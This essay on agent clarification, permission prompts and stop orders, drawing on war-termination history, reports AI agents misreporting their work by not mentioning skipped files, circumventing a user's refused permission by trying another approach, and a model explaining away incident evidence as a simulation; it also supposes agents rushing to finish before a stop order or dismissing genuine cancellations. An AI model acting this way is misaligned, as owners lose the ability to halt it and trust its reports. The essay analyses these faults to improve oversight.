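*LHAW* (2026) used a language model to judge the questions agents asked. In sessions where the agent asked something, the judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% and Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31%. Across all models, it found that agents asked too little in 26% of these sessions, and in 48% of those where the task failed. Asking more might have saved some of the failed tasks, but hard tasks may also be both harder to ask about and harder to complete. The most common fault was poor wording, mainly because agents packed several questions into one.

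The user also has to be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, treats this as a separate requirement from whether the answer would help. Someone who reports a bug can usually say what they expected to happen, but often doesn't know which part of the code caused it.

An agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies research agents, counts this separately from asking a question and from failing to notice that anything is unclear. For the overnight agent, stating an assumption is much less disruptive than waking the owner. It works well if the owner can easily reverse the result in the morning, but it is a bad way to decide whether to delete the old database.

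Telling agents to ask more may not help all of them. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests models in different harnesses on 48 tasks with ambiguous or missing information. It found that the same change to a harness can help one model and hurt another.

All of these studies test whether agents ask about unclear instructions, but not whether they ask if their work is good enough to stop. Agents may well be worse at the second. The agents that skipped files in OverclaimBench usually didn't mention it, and an agent that doesn't report a gap is unlikely to ask whether the gap matters.

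### People who approve without reading

Asking helps only if the person pays attention to the question. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models this with an agent that chooses whether to act or ask and a person who chooses whether to trust or oversee it. Oversight happens only if the agent asks and the person has chosen to oversee.

Many people seem to trust the agent, or at least to click "allow". *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users of AI agents before testing a new permission system. Only 3 said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The sample is tiny, and people may misreport their habits.

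A larger collection of incidents supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt left out information the user needed. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever the script contains. Because the study only covers reported problems, it can't show how often automatic approval causes one.

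In the hotel example, if Alice approves everything, asking her is worth 10, the same as booking without asking. If she reads one request in five and approves the rest unread, asking is worth 11.6, a gain of 1.6 instead of the 8 it would be if she read them all. Asking is then no longer worthwhile if the interruption reduces the value by 2. Every unnecessary question also makes the user less likely to read the next one, so an agent that applies the stopping rule to each question separately will ask too many.

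Developers have tried several ways to reduce permission prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code when the agent can act freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach. The sandbox works only if someone has set it up correctly. Some other tools ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step, but the agent may discover halfway through that the plan was wrong.

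Another way is to let a second model approve requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that this was often the only alternative to asking the user, who may have little or no control over how the second model decides.

Better prompts help too. The system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* offers users limited permissions, such as access to one folder, and participants granted these about 3.5 times as often as they did with ordinary prompts. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that a prompt show the harness's own warning first, because the agent itself writes the description of what it wants to do. It also requires that stopping a job withdraw every open request, so that the owner can't accidentally restart the job by answering an old prompt. Four of the five harnesses it tested wait indefinitely for an answer, which is a problem if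 nobody is there to give one.

When a user refuses permission, an agent may treat the refusal as a ban on one command even though the user wanted it to give up the whole idea. A user interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The user couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set.

### The case for letting the agent decide

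The best argument against asking is that people delegate work to avoid making every decision themselves. Suppose an overnight job involves 40 decisions, the agent gets 97% of them right, and we count each mistake as a loss of 10 and each question as a loss of 2. The expected loss is 12 if the agent decides everything itself, and 80 if it asks about every decision, which would also keep the owner up all night. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action as agents' jobs get longer. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk and how easily someone could undo the action, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable.

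The agent may also know more than its principal. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that a robot with a perfect model of what a person wants can always do better than one that blindly follows orders. But if the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should. Irrelevant details in the model make the robot obey more, so the authors suggest erring toward a more complex model.

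Garber and colleagues give an example in which always asking is a mistake even though the human is perfectly rational. Someone wants to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs the old or the new operating system, and their assistant knows whether its code is for the old or the new one. Each combination is equally likely. Running matching code scores 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, which scores -5, while old code fails on the new system without crashing it, which scores -1.

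If the assistant always waits for approval, the pair can average at most 1 point, because the user doesn't know which code they are approving. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75.

The assistant in this example can't tell the user which code it has, though. If it could, the user would approve only the matching code, and the average would be 2. So when an agent can write a full message, how it asks also matters. "Can I continue?" is a much worse question than one that lists what the agent has tested, what it hasn't, and what it plans to do next.

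Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other does, that side can decide alone without loss. This suggests that in the overnight migration, the agent should compile the two modules itself instead of asking whether they compile, since it can find out more easily than the owner can. But the owner knows better than the agent whether they still want the migration. Even if the agent is certain that its code works, it is worth asking the owner before doing anything hard to undo, such as converting the live database.

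## How do armies end a war, and why does fighting go on afterwards?

A general fighting far from home, like the overnight agent, may know more about the work than the government that ordered it, but less about whether the government still wants it done. Armies therefore have written rules on who may declare an operation over, and international law has a rule on how the troops must be told. But soldiers and sailors have often fought on after the two sides agreed to stop, for reasons so different that no single remedy would have prevented every case.

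### Who may end an operation

American doctrine separates the standard for ending an operation from the result the military is supposed to produce. *Joint Planning* (2017), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's handbook for operations involving more than one service, calls the standard "termination criteria". These are "specified standards approved by the President and/or SecDef" (the Secretary of Defense) that a force must meet "before military operations can be concluded". The result is the military end state, a list of conditions whose fulfillment "defines achievement of all military objectives". Once the force reaches it, the President normally no longer needs military power as the main way to pursue any remaining national aims.

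Suppose the United States sends a force to drive an invader out of an ally's border province. The President's political aim is for the ally to govern its whole territory again. The termination criteria might be that no invading units remain inside the border, that the ally's own troops hold the crossings, and that a ceasefire has lasted 30 days. The military end state might be that the invader has no working tanks within range of the border and that the ally has enough trained brigades to defend it. The commander could reach that end state in six weeks and still have to stay because the ceasefire is only a week old. Because the criteria can change after approval, the President could also drop a criterion and bring the force home early.

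The handbook tells planners to settle the termination criteria first, because the end state and the objectives follow from them. But it later says that the conditions of the end state "contribute to developing termination criteria", so planners probably work back and forth between the two. The standing campaign plans of the big American commands, which cover daily activity such as exercises with allies, don't normally include termination criteria. These plans are more like a thermostat, which runs continuously, than a software migration, which has an end.

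Within these limits, the field commander decides how to fight. The commander works out a general approach for the Secretary to approve, and briefs the Secretary on the proposed end state so the Secretary can check it against the criteria. The commander also issues a statement of intent, which gives the purpose of the operation, the end state and the risks the commander will accept. This lets subordinates act without further orders when events don't follow the plan. The commander can also plan an operational pause, which the handbook defines as a temporary halt, but the President or the Secretary decides when to declare the whole operation over.

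General Douglas MacArthur tested that limit in Korea. In March 1951, President Truman was preparing to announce that the United States was ready to discuss a settlement. MacArthur knew this and published his own statement, which threatened China with a wider war and offered to meet the enemy commander. Truman dropped the announcement and dismissed MacArthur the following month.

At least one newer edition has replaced the 2017 handbook. The 2020 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* describes the objective, in its executive summary, as the most important element of an operation's design and the one planners should determine first. The division of authority is much the same. The President gives strategic guidance, the Secretary ensures military action supports national objectives, and the commanders turn the guidance into plans. According to a notice in the Joint Chiefs of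 Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, since January 2019 joint doctrine has been official advice and the commander's judgment is "paramount in all situations". That gives commanders more freedom to depart from the handbook, but not the President's authority to end a war.

NATO's equivalent, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (AJP-5, June 2026), uses "end state" for a political goal, whereas the American handbook distinguishes a military end state from a national one. NATO defines the end state as "the political-strategic statement of conditions that defines an acceptable concluding situation". The body that directs the operation, usually the North Atlantic Council of member governments, should state it well before committing any forces.

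| Decision | United States (2017 edition) | NATO (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| Political aim | The President sets it | The North Atlantic Council usually sets it |
| Termination criteria | The President, the Secretary of Defense or both approve them | The political-strategic level defines them and passes them down |
| Military goals | The commander briefs a military end state to the Secretary | Strategic planners set military objectives that serve the political end state |
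| Methods | The commander chooses, within an approved approach | The commander chooses, within an approved plan |

NATO also expects commanders to keep checking whether the original end state and criteria are still valid and attainable. They report their findings in regular reviews, and the level above decides how to respond. Under the doctrine, an operation may end because NATO stops it for local or strategic reasons, the host country ends it, or NATO hands over to someone else. A host country can therefore send home a force that has met none of its criteria, much as the owner cancelled the migration with two modules still broken.

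Outsiders have no authority to end a war. IRSEM's *How do wars end* (2026) points out that Britain and the European Union's members want the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran to end but can't end them because they aren't fighting in them. The study adds that they probably wouldn't know how to end them well even if they were fighting.

### Planning the start and hoping for the end

Fred Charles Iklé, who headed social science at RAND and later became a senior Pentagon official, argued in *Every War Must End* (1971) that governments plan the start of wars much better than the end. They count ships, fuel and men in detail, but merely hope that winning battles will get the enemy to make peace.

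One of Iklé's examples is Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. *There is No New Thing Under the Sun* (Bryen, 2019), a review of the book, quotes a memorandum in which the Japanese service chiefs wrote that it would be "well-nigh impossible to expect the surrender of the United States". They hoped to establish an invincible position and then somehow influence events until the war ended. The navy's chief of staff told the Emperor that even a decisive naval victory wouldn't end the war. The leaders then discussed when to attack rather than whether to attack at all.

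Japan did have a plan of sorts, so the example needs some qualification. Engelsberg Ideas' *How wars end* mentions a "Draft Proposal for Hastening the End of the War", which Japan's military and civilian leaders adopted on 15 November 1941, about three weeks before Pearl Harbor. Under the proposal, Germany and Italy would help defeat Britain, and the Americans would then lose the will to continue. Most of the plan therefore depended on what other countries did.

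Jeffrey Record, a defense analyst, argues that Japan's decision has to be judged against the alternatives, which were economic suffocation or giving up its empire on the Asian mainland. A government that finds both unbearable may start a war even though it knows it can't foresee the end, so the decision wasn't simply careless. Better planning wouldn't have given Japan a good option.

Iklé concluded that leaders who take a country to war owe it a military and diplomatic strategy for ending the fighting on good terms, according to *Every War Must End* (2013), Michael Krepon's Arms Control Wonk essay about Iklé's book. In the preface to a revised edition, Iklé added that the United States shouldn't send troops merely to show resolve, or bomb targets merely to punish an enemy.

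When Iklé's book came out, Kirkus Reviews (1971) complained that it drew "heavily on the wisdom of hindsight" and found much of the advice obvious. The first complaint is fair, because Iklé's main cases are the two world wars and Korea, all long and terrible. To show that governments usually plan endings badly, one would also have to count the wars that ended roughly as planned.

Iklé is more convincing on why governments put off the decision to stop once a war is going badly. The more people have died, the more the public expects from a settlement, because it wants the result to justify the losses. Ministers can't easily hold a frank debate about removing the leader they advise, even when peace depends on it. If they belittle the aims of the war, they imply that soldiers are dying for nothing. Engelsberg Ideas recounts that in 1945 Japan's leaders had no viable military options left but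 still insisted above all on preserving the imperial institution.

### How the decision has to reach the troops

When two governments agree to stop fighting, their soldiers have to be told. Article 38 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, rules on land warfare attached to an international treaty, requires the parties to give notice of an armistice "officially and in good time to the competent authorities and to the troops". Hostilities stop immediately after the notification, or on the date fixed.

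An armistice only suspends the fighting. Under Article 36 of the Hague Regulations, either side can resume operations after giving the agreed warning if the armistice has no set length. The armistice of November 1918 was initially set for 36 days, and the two sides extended it several times before signing a peace treaty the following June. Article 37 distinguishes a general armistice, which covers all the fighting between the states, from a local one, which covers certain units within a fixed area.

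Article 38 requires official notice to the troops as well as headquarters, so a rumor or a newspaper report isn't enough. But it also allows an armistice to begin on a fixed date, so soldiers can know about it and still lawfully fight until then. In Korea, the two sides signed at 10 a.m. on 27 July 1953, and the armistice took effect at 10 p.m.

The article doesn't cover a unit that nobody manages to reach. Since the duty to give notice falls on the governments, soldiers who fight on because they don't know about the armistice have probably not broken the rule themselves. They can still endanger the armistice, because Article 40 allows one side to denounce it after a serious violation by the other and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting at once. Giving notice also can't stop a landmine, because there is no one to notify.

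### New Orleans, January 1815: no decision yet

The Battle of New Orleans is usually described as taking place after the War of 1812 was over, because news of the peace crossed the Atlantic too slowly. British and American negotiators had signed the Treaty of Ghent on 24 December 1814. On 8 January 1815, Andrew Jackson's troops repelled a British attack outside the city. The British lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured, and the Americans fewer than 100.

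But the war was not legally over, because the treaty would end hostilities only when both governments had ratified it without changes. The British did so within days. The ship carrying the treaty didn't reach New York until 11 February, the Senate approved it on 16 February, and the two governments exchanged ratifications on the 17th. When the armies fought at New Orleans, the negotiators had agreed on a text, but the United States had not yet accepted it.

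A faster messenger to Louisiana would not have prevented the battle. In October 1814, Lord Bathurst, the British minister responsible for the war, had told General Edward Pakenham, who was on the way to take command, that if he heard news of a treaty he should keep fighting until official word came that the President had ratified it. The caution was reasonable, because in 1807 President Jefferson had refused even to submit a treaty with Britain to the Senate. Slow communication mattered mainly because it delayed ratification. A transatlantic telegraph could have prevented the battle by letting the Americans ratify the treaty within days of the signing.

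The negotiators knew that the news would take months to reach every ship, so they wrote cut-off dates for captures into the treaty, with later dates for more distant waters. Either side had to return any ship it captured after the cut-off.

| Where the capture took place | Days after ratification | Cut-off in 1815 |
|---|---|---|
| Off the coast of North America | 12 | 1 March |
| Rest of the North Atlantic, the Gulf of Mexico and the West Indies | 30 | 19 March |
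| North Sea, Baltic and Mediterranean | 40 | 29 March |
| South Atlantic, as far as the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 | 18 April |
| Everywhere else south of the equator | 90 | 18 May |
| All other parts of the world | 120 | 17 June |

The timetable settled some awkward cases in advance. On 20 February, three days after ratification, the American frigate *Constitution* captured two British warships near Madeira. The cut-off there was a month away, so the capture counted, and one of the ships later served in the American navy. After the cut-off, a captain who hadn't heard the news could still take a ship but couldn't keep it. This removed the profit from fighting late, but it couldn't undo any deaths. On 30 June, well after the last cut-off, the American sloop *Peacock* met the *Nautilus*, a small warship of the East India Company, in the strait between Java and Sumatra. The British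 told the American captain about the peace, but he suspected a trick, demanded that they lower their flag, and opened fire when they refused. Several of the *Nautilus*'s crew died. The next day the Americans accepted that the war was over and gave the ship back.

On land, Jackson was just as strict about official notice. Unofficial news of the peace reached New Orleans in February, but he kept the city under martial law until formal confirmation came on 13 March. Meanwhile, he jailed a state legislator who had criticized the continued martial law in a newspaper, and then the federal judge who ordered the legislator's release. Waiting for official confirmation protects an army from tricks, but it also prolongs the emergency powers of the commander, who decides what counts as official.

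### 11 November 1918: an hour still ahead

On the Western Front, fighting continued after both sides had agreed to stop and most of the troops knew about it, because the armistice hadn't yet taken effect. German and Allied delegates signed it shortly after 5 a.m. in the forest of Compiègne, and it took effect at 11 a.m.

The decision had already taken weeks. Germany had asked President Wilson for an armistice at the start of October. When the German delegates met the Allied commander, Marshal Ferdinand Foch, on 8 November, they asked for an immediate halt to the fighting while their government considered the terms. Foch refused and gave them 72 hours, until 11 a.m. on 11 November, to accept.

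The historian Joseph Persico, in *Eleventh Month, Eleventh Day, Eleventh Hour* (2004), put the casualties on all sides on the last day at 10,944, including 2,738 dead. These figures include men killed or wounded before the delegates signed, so it's hard to say how many died in the six hours afterwards. Official death records don't settle it either, because they give the same date for men who died that day of older wounds, and the French army recorded some of its last deaths as 10 November.

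Some delay was justified because the order had to pass from Foch's headquarters through several levels of command to forward positions, some of which only a runner could reach. If each unit had stopped as soon as it heard, some would have been in the open while the enemy opposite was still shooting. Setting a common hour reduces that danger, although no exchange of messages over unreliable lines can make both sides completely certain that they will stop together.

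Some troops went on attacking even though they already had the news. Foch's order gave the hour when fighting would stop and barred Allied troops from advancing beyond the line they had reached by then. The American headquarters passed on the hour without telling commanders what to do until it came, so they decided for themselves. Some kept their men under cover. Others ordered attacks, although the armistice required the Germans to leave France and Belgium within 15 days and the Allies would soon have walked into the same places unopposed.

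The commander of the American 89th Division sent troops to take the town of Stenay that morning, partly because it had baths and the men hadn't been able to wash properly for some time. The Americans suffered more than 300 casualties in the attack. Near the village of Chaumont-devant-Damvillers, Henry Gunther, an American private who had been demoted from sergeant, charged a German machine-gun post. The Germans, who knew when the armistice would begin, tried to wave him back and then fired. He died at 10:59. Friends believed he had wanted to win back his rank, and the army restored it after the war.

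General John Pershing, the American commander, later defended the fighting to a congressional committee. He argued that the Allies couldn't know whether the Germans were sincere or playing for time, and that no sensible commander would relax just because the two sides were discussing an armistice. This is a good argument for the days of negotiation, but a much weaker one for the hours after the Germans signed at 5 a.m. An order to hold positions and fire only if attacked would have kept nearly all the protection Pershing wanted.

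### East Africa, November 1918: slow news

By November 1918, the German forces in East Africa under Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck had spent years evading a much larger Allied army and had just crossed into Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia. They had no working connection with Berlin. The armistice took effect on 11 November, but they were still fighting British forces two days later.

In his memoirs, Lettow-Vorbeck says he learned of the armistice on 13 November from a British telegram that the Germans had taken from a captured motorcyclist. In many British accounts, Hector Croad, a local magistrate, brought the news under a white flag the next day. In the captured telegram, General van Deventer, the British commander, gave the hour of the armistice, told Lettow-Vorbeck that British troops had orders to stop fighting unless attacked, and suggested that the Germans stay where they were so that further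 messages could reach them.

Fighting continued here only because the news arrived late. The telegraph carried it quickly from Europe to British headquarters, but no line reached the German column, which was moving and trying not to be found. Lettow-Vorbeck stopped fighting once the message arrived. It helped that the British had promised to stop first, since a commander who doubted them could wait to see whether they did.

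After the ceasefire, the armistice still required the Germans to evacuate East Africa within a period that the Allies would set. Lettow-Vorbeck objected when the British treated this as a surrender, but complied. On 25 November, two weeks after the armistice, about 155 Germans and nearly 1,200 African soldiers laid down their weapons at Abercorn.

### The *Shenandoah*, 1865: reports without proof

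The *Shenandoah* was a Confederate warship that hunted Northern merchant ships during the American Civil War. Its captain, James Waddell, was looking for whaling ships in the Bering Sea in June 1865. General Robert E. Lee had surrendered the main Confederate army on 9 April, and the last large force had given up by early June.

On 22 June, the captain of a captured whaler told Waddell that the war was over. Waddell asked for documents, and the captain had none. A day later, another captured ship had San Francisco newspapers that reported Lee's surrender but also printed a proclamation by Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, promising to carry on the war with new energy. Waddell took the proclamation as proof that the South was still fighting. From 22 to 28 June, the *Shenandoah* captured two dozen ships and burned most of them.

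Waddell had some reason to doubt that the war was over. The whalers' captains and crews wanted to save their ships, so they would have claimed it was over whether or not it was. Lee had surrendered one army, not the whole Confederacy. But Davis had issued the proclamation on 4 April, five days before Lee's surrender, so it was not evidence of how the government had responded to the surrender. Waddell would have learned more by putting the two reports in date order than by weighing one against the other.

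On 2 August, the *Shenandoah* met the *Barracouta*, a British ship 13 days out of San Francisco. The British captain confirmed that the Confederate armies had surrendered and that Davis was a prisoner. Britain had been neutral, and he had nothing to gain by lying. Waddell had the guns stowed below deck and sailed to Liverpool, where he surrendered the ship to the British on 6 November.

The government that had commissioned the *Shenandoah* no longer existed, so it couldn't have settled the question sooner by recalling the ship. Like an agent whose principal has died, Waddell had to work out from the circumstances that his mandate was gone. The crew also had a reason to prefer the older news, because they feared that the United States would hang them as pirates if they had no government behind them. Japanese soldiers who held out for decades after 1945 had similar trouble deciding which reports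 to trust.

### The same faults in a software agent

These cases involve six different faults, each with a counterpart in software. Several can occur together, as they did on 11 November.

| Fault | Military case | Matching fault in a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| No decision yet | New Orleans | The owner has drafted a cancellation that still needs a manager's approval, so the agent keeps working under a valid mandate. |
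| Decision delayed | The weeks before 11 November 1918 | The owner suspects that the migration is pointless but lets it run because it has already cost so much. |
| Later effective time | The morning of 11 November 1918 | The owner cancels with effect from 6 a.m., and the agent starts risky new changes at 5:30. |
| Slow news | East Africa | The owner cancels at 3 a.m., but the agent doesn't check for messages until 4. |
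| Message disbelieved | The *Shenandoah* | The agent reads a genuine cancellation and dismisses it as a forgery. |
| Incentive to continue | Stenay and Henry Gunther | The agent's training rewarded only completed tasks, so it rushes to finish before the stop order takes effect. |

A faster channel would deliver news sooner, but it wouldn't help an agent that doubts what it reads. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 saw the evidence but explained most of it away as part of a simulation. A harness that can end the process by itself works regardless of the agent's beliefs or incentives, an advantage no government had over the *Shenandoah*. But the harness can't help while the owner is still deciding.

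The clearest lesson from 11 November is that a stop order with a later effective time should also state what the agent may do until then. For the migration, the owner could allow the agent to finish the file it is editing and save its work, but not to begin converting the live database. On the model of the timetable in the Treaty of Ghent, the harness could also record when the mandate ended and discard any later changes to the code, whether or not the agent knew it had ended. That would work for edits in a separate copy of the code, which are easy to reverse, but not for e-mails the agent had already sent.

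## Why did isolated soldiers refuse to believe that the war was over?

Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945, and millions of its soldiers went home over the next two years. A few stayed in hiding for much longer. More than fifty returned between 1950 and 1960, and Indonesian troops found the last known one in December 1974. The historian Beatrice Trefalt (2003), in *Japanese Army Stragglers and Memories of the War in Japan, 1950–1975*, attributes their long hiding to fear, shame and disbelief, "either singly or in combination". Hiroo Onoda, a lieutenant, held out on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974. Disbelief is easiest to study in his case because he received many messages that the war was over and later explained why he rejected them.

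### Orders without an end

The army sent Onoda to Lubang in December 1944 to destroy the island's airstrip and pier before the Americans could use them. Officers who outranked him stopped him, and American troops landed two months later. Onoda, who had trained in guerrilla warfare, led three other soldiers into the mountains.

Hiroo Onoda's orders forbade him to surrender or kill himself. According to History Hit's *Hiroo Onoda*, his superiors said it might take three years or five, but "whatever happens we'll come back for you".

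After the Americans had taken the island, these orders gave Onoda no way to tell when his task was over. The three or five years were only an estimate, so his orders still applied when they ran out. Silence from headquarters and enemy appeals to give up were both consistent with the orders. The only ending his superiors had described was a visit from his own side. Trefalt points out that the army's general training included no plans for retreat or defeat.

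### The messages he rejected

In October 1945, another group of holdouts showed Onoda's men a leaflet that islanders had left behind. It said that the war had ended on 15 August and told the soldiers to come down from the mountains. The men decided it was enemy propaganda because somebody had recently shot at them, which they thought wouldn't happen in peacetime. But people might well shoot at armed men who hadn't surrendered, whether or not the war was over.

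Near the end of the year, aircraft dropped a printed surrender order from General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded the Fourteenth Area Army in the Philippines. Onoda's group studied it closely. Onoda had some training in propaganda, and History Hit reports that he found the order full of errors and concluded that the Americans had forged it. But the surrender was real. *America at war! (1941-1945)* reproduces the document of 3 September 1945 in which the commanders of Japan's forces in the Philippines surrendered unconditionally on the Emperor's behalf. Yamashita had far more authority than any of the people who later spoke to Onoda, but anyone with a printing press and an aircraft could have produced the leaflet.

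One of the four, Yuichi Akatsu, left in 1949 and surrendered six months later. The others considered him a deserter and became more cautious. In February 1952, aircraft dropped letters and photographs from the remaining men's families. These were much harder to fake than a printed order, but the men decided that they were a trick too. Akatsu's surrender may have made a trick seem more plausible, because he could have told the enemy who the others were.

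Philippine soldiers killed Shoichi Shimada in 1954, which left only Onoda and Kinshichi Kozuka. In 1959, a search party that included both men's brothers spent months on the island. Trefalt quotes Onoda's recollection that he told Kozuka the Americans were starting "another one of their fake rescue operations". The two men moved to a part of the island where they couldn't hear the loudspeakers. The group had examined the evidence in 1945 before rejecting it, but by 1959 Onoda and Kozuka were avoiding it.

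Police killed Kozuka in October 1972, while he and Onoda were raiding farmers' supplies. Another search followed and lasted six months. Onoda's brother, sister and 83-year-old father took part, but Onoda stayed hidden.

### The order he accepted

On 20 February 1974, Onoda approached Norio Suzuki, a 24-year-old traveler who had been looking for him. Suzuki told him the war was over, and Onoda replied that it wasn't over for him. *Final straggler* (Mike Dash History, 2015) quotes Onoda's later recollection that he was angry Suzuki expected a simple statement to bring him home. Suzuki had no authority over him and had brought no orders. The two talked through the night, and Onoda said he would surrender if his former superior, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, ordered him to in person.

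Taniguchi had become a bookseller. He flew to Lubang, and on 9 March he read Onoda an order in three parts:

1. By command of the Emperor, the Fourteenth Area Army had ceased all combat.
2. Under a numbered command from military headquarters, the Special Squadron, to which Onoda belonged, no longer had any military duties.
3. Its units and members were to stop operations at once and report to the nearest superior officer. If they couldn't find one, they were to contact American or Philippine forces and follow their instructions.

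The first part attributed the decision to Taniguchi's superiors, so Onoda didn't have to accept a major's word over the orders of more senior officers. The second ended his mission. An order merely to cease fire would have left the mission in place, and he might have resumed it later. The third specified whom he should obey next. His original orders had forbidden surrender, but his own army now required him to go to the Philippine forces. He surrendered to them the next day.

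The order had little legal force. The army in whose name it was issued had not existed for decades, and Taniguchi, by then a bookseller, had no authority to relieve anyone of military duty. Strictly speaking, he wasn't Onoda's immediate superior either, since that was a general who had since died. Onoda still accepted the order from him, after rejecting a surrender order in the name of a general who did have authority over him. Onoda knew Taniguchi's face, and Taniguchi had a connection to Onoda's original instructions. A forger would have found both very hard to imitate.

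But finding the right officer probably wasn't enough. Trefalt lists Taniguchi among those who joined the failed search of 1972 and 1973. By 1974 Onoda had lost his last companion, was almost 52, and had set the terms of the meeting himself. He may have been looking for an acceptable way to stop, and it's impossible to say how much the order influenced his decision.

### Did Onoda know?

There are good reasons to doubt Onoda's account of his long war. His memoir, *No Surrender* (1974), presents it as an honest mistake. According to Inquirer's *Hiroo Onoda* (2014), the memoir says he convinced himself and his companions that the appeals were enemy ploys.

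Onoda had plenty of news. When Suzuki met him, he took a transistor radio from his knapsack and talked knowledgeably about current events. He had read newspapers left by search parties, and he knew that Shoichi Yokoi, another holdout, had turned up on Guam two years earlier. The Americans would have found it very hard to invent all of this for a few men on a small island.

Other soldiers on Lubang also worked out the truth much sooner. About forty of them surrendered in March 1946. Onoda wrote that they gave up because they were hungry, but Trefalt reports that the men remembered surrendering because they realized the war was over. In 1959, Akatsu told a Japanese parliamentary committee that Onoda and Kozuka must have known the war was over after a search party came in 1954, but feared retribution for the people they had killed. Akatsu knew both men well, but he had left them several years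 before that search, so he was partly guessing.

Shin Tsuda, who ghostwrote the memoir, later published a book disowning its portrait of Onoda. Searching for Onoda's *An Imaginary Hero*, a page by the makers of a documentary, translates a passage in which Tsuda says Onoda's explanations of how he had understood the defeat were "full of contradictions". It also reports a stronger claim by Tsuda's son, who says Onoda told him he had known the war was over. The son says Tsuda believed this too. His claim rests on his memory of a private conversation, so it is weaker evidence than the radio and newspapers.

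In support of Onoda, the memoir describes his shock when Taniguchi read the order. In a passage quoted by Together We Served, he asks himself, "what had I been doing for all these years?" But the memoir is the account in doubt. The Buzz's *Onoda, The Man Who Refused To Surrender* quotes a third possibility from Trefalt, that he "might have found it easier to convince himself that he didn't know". This fits the evidence best, at least for the later years, because Onoda had enough information to conclude that the war was over but also had strong reasons not to.

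One of those reasons was the killings. Trefalt says the holdouts had killed more than thirty islanders since 1945 and injured many others, while other accounts say they killed up to thirty. In 1996, the council of Looc, a town on Lubang, asked Onoda to compensate the families of seven people he had allegedly killed. According to HistoryNet, his autobiography "barely admitted" to the violence against local people. While he believed the war was still on, he could think of the victims as enemies. Each death made the truth harder to accept, because it would mean he had been killing civilians in peacetime. President Marcos pardoned him on 11 March 1974, after he had surrendered, but he couldn't have counted on that beforehand.

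### Soldiers who had the news and soldiers who didn't

*Unexpected returns*, a doctoral thesis (Trefalt, 2001), distinguishes in its abstract between soldiers who "had not known" that the war was over and those who "had refused to believe" it. Soldiers who only lacked information often stopped holding out soon after they got it. Twenty men were hiding in a tunnel on Corregidor, an island in Manila Bay, when some of them went to collect water and found a newspaper reporting that the war was over. They surrendered on 1 January 1946. Onoda, by contrast, had several newspapers and kept fighting.

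A unit with its own radio and an intact chain of command could stop even sooner. *Col. Ryoichi Tozuka signs the surrender instrument* includes an account by one of the colonel's men on the Philippine island of Panay. On 13 August 1945, their radio squad picked up an American broadcast that Japan had offered to surrender. The narrator told the squad to keep quiet and go on listening. Two days later he heard the Emperor's announcement and reported it to Tozuka, who told the company commanders. The men were relieved and feasted that night. They had been as wary of enemy news as Onoda was, but they could check it, and their commander accepted what they found.

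The best-known holdouts had different amounts of information:

| Holdout | What he knew | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Sakae Ōba, Saipan | For three months after the surrender, he had no order from his own side to stop. | A Japanese general brought him written orders, and he surrendered with 46 men in December 1945. |
| Masashi Itō, Guam | He had no reliable news and expected the Americans to kill him. | Islanders caught his companion in May 1960, and the companion helped find him. |
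| Shoichi Yokoi, Guam | He had known since about 1952 that the war was over and that Japan had probably lost. | Two hunters came across him in January 1972. |
| Teruo Nakamura, Morotai | He seems not to have known that the war was over and had met nobody for about 20 years. | Indonesian soldiers surrounded his hut in December 1974. |

Nakamura is the clearest case of missing information. He had joined the Japanese army from Taiwan, then a Japanese colony. Early in 1945, his commanders told the troops on Morotai to live off the jungle and fight as guerrillas. He left the other survivors in the early 1950s because, he said, they had threatened him. After they went home in 1956, he seems to have received no message about the war's end that he could believe or reject.

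Yokoi, by contrast, already believed the leaflets, so more of them would not have helped. He hid for another twenty years because he thought his own army would try him as a deserter, and that the Americans or the islanders would kill him if they found him. He needed a credible promise that nobody would punish him. He was also ashamed. A chapter title in his memoir, *Private Yokoi's War and Life on Guam, 1944–1972*, quotes the army's rule that no soldier should live to "incur the shame of becoming a prisoner of war".

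Itō and his companion, Bunzō Minagawa, show how long suspicion can last. When they spoke to their families by telephone from a hospital on Guam, both men checked that the voices were real by asking obscure questions about the past, which a stranger was unlikely to know the answers to. Even so, Trefalt writes that until they left the air base in Japan on their way home, they remained afraid that someone would kill them.

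### How disbelief feeds itself

Even a soldier who reasons well can receive many true messages and remain unconvinced. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why:

new odds = old odds × P(message if the war is over) / P(message if it isn't)

Suppose a soldier starts with odds of 1 to 20 that the war is over, a probability of just under 5%. Then he finds five leaflets, each 1.5 times as likely to appear if the war is over as if it isn't. If the leaflets are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the probability rises to about 28%.

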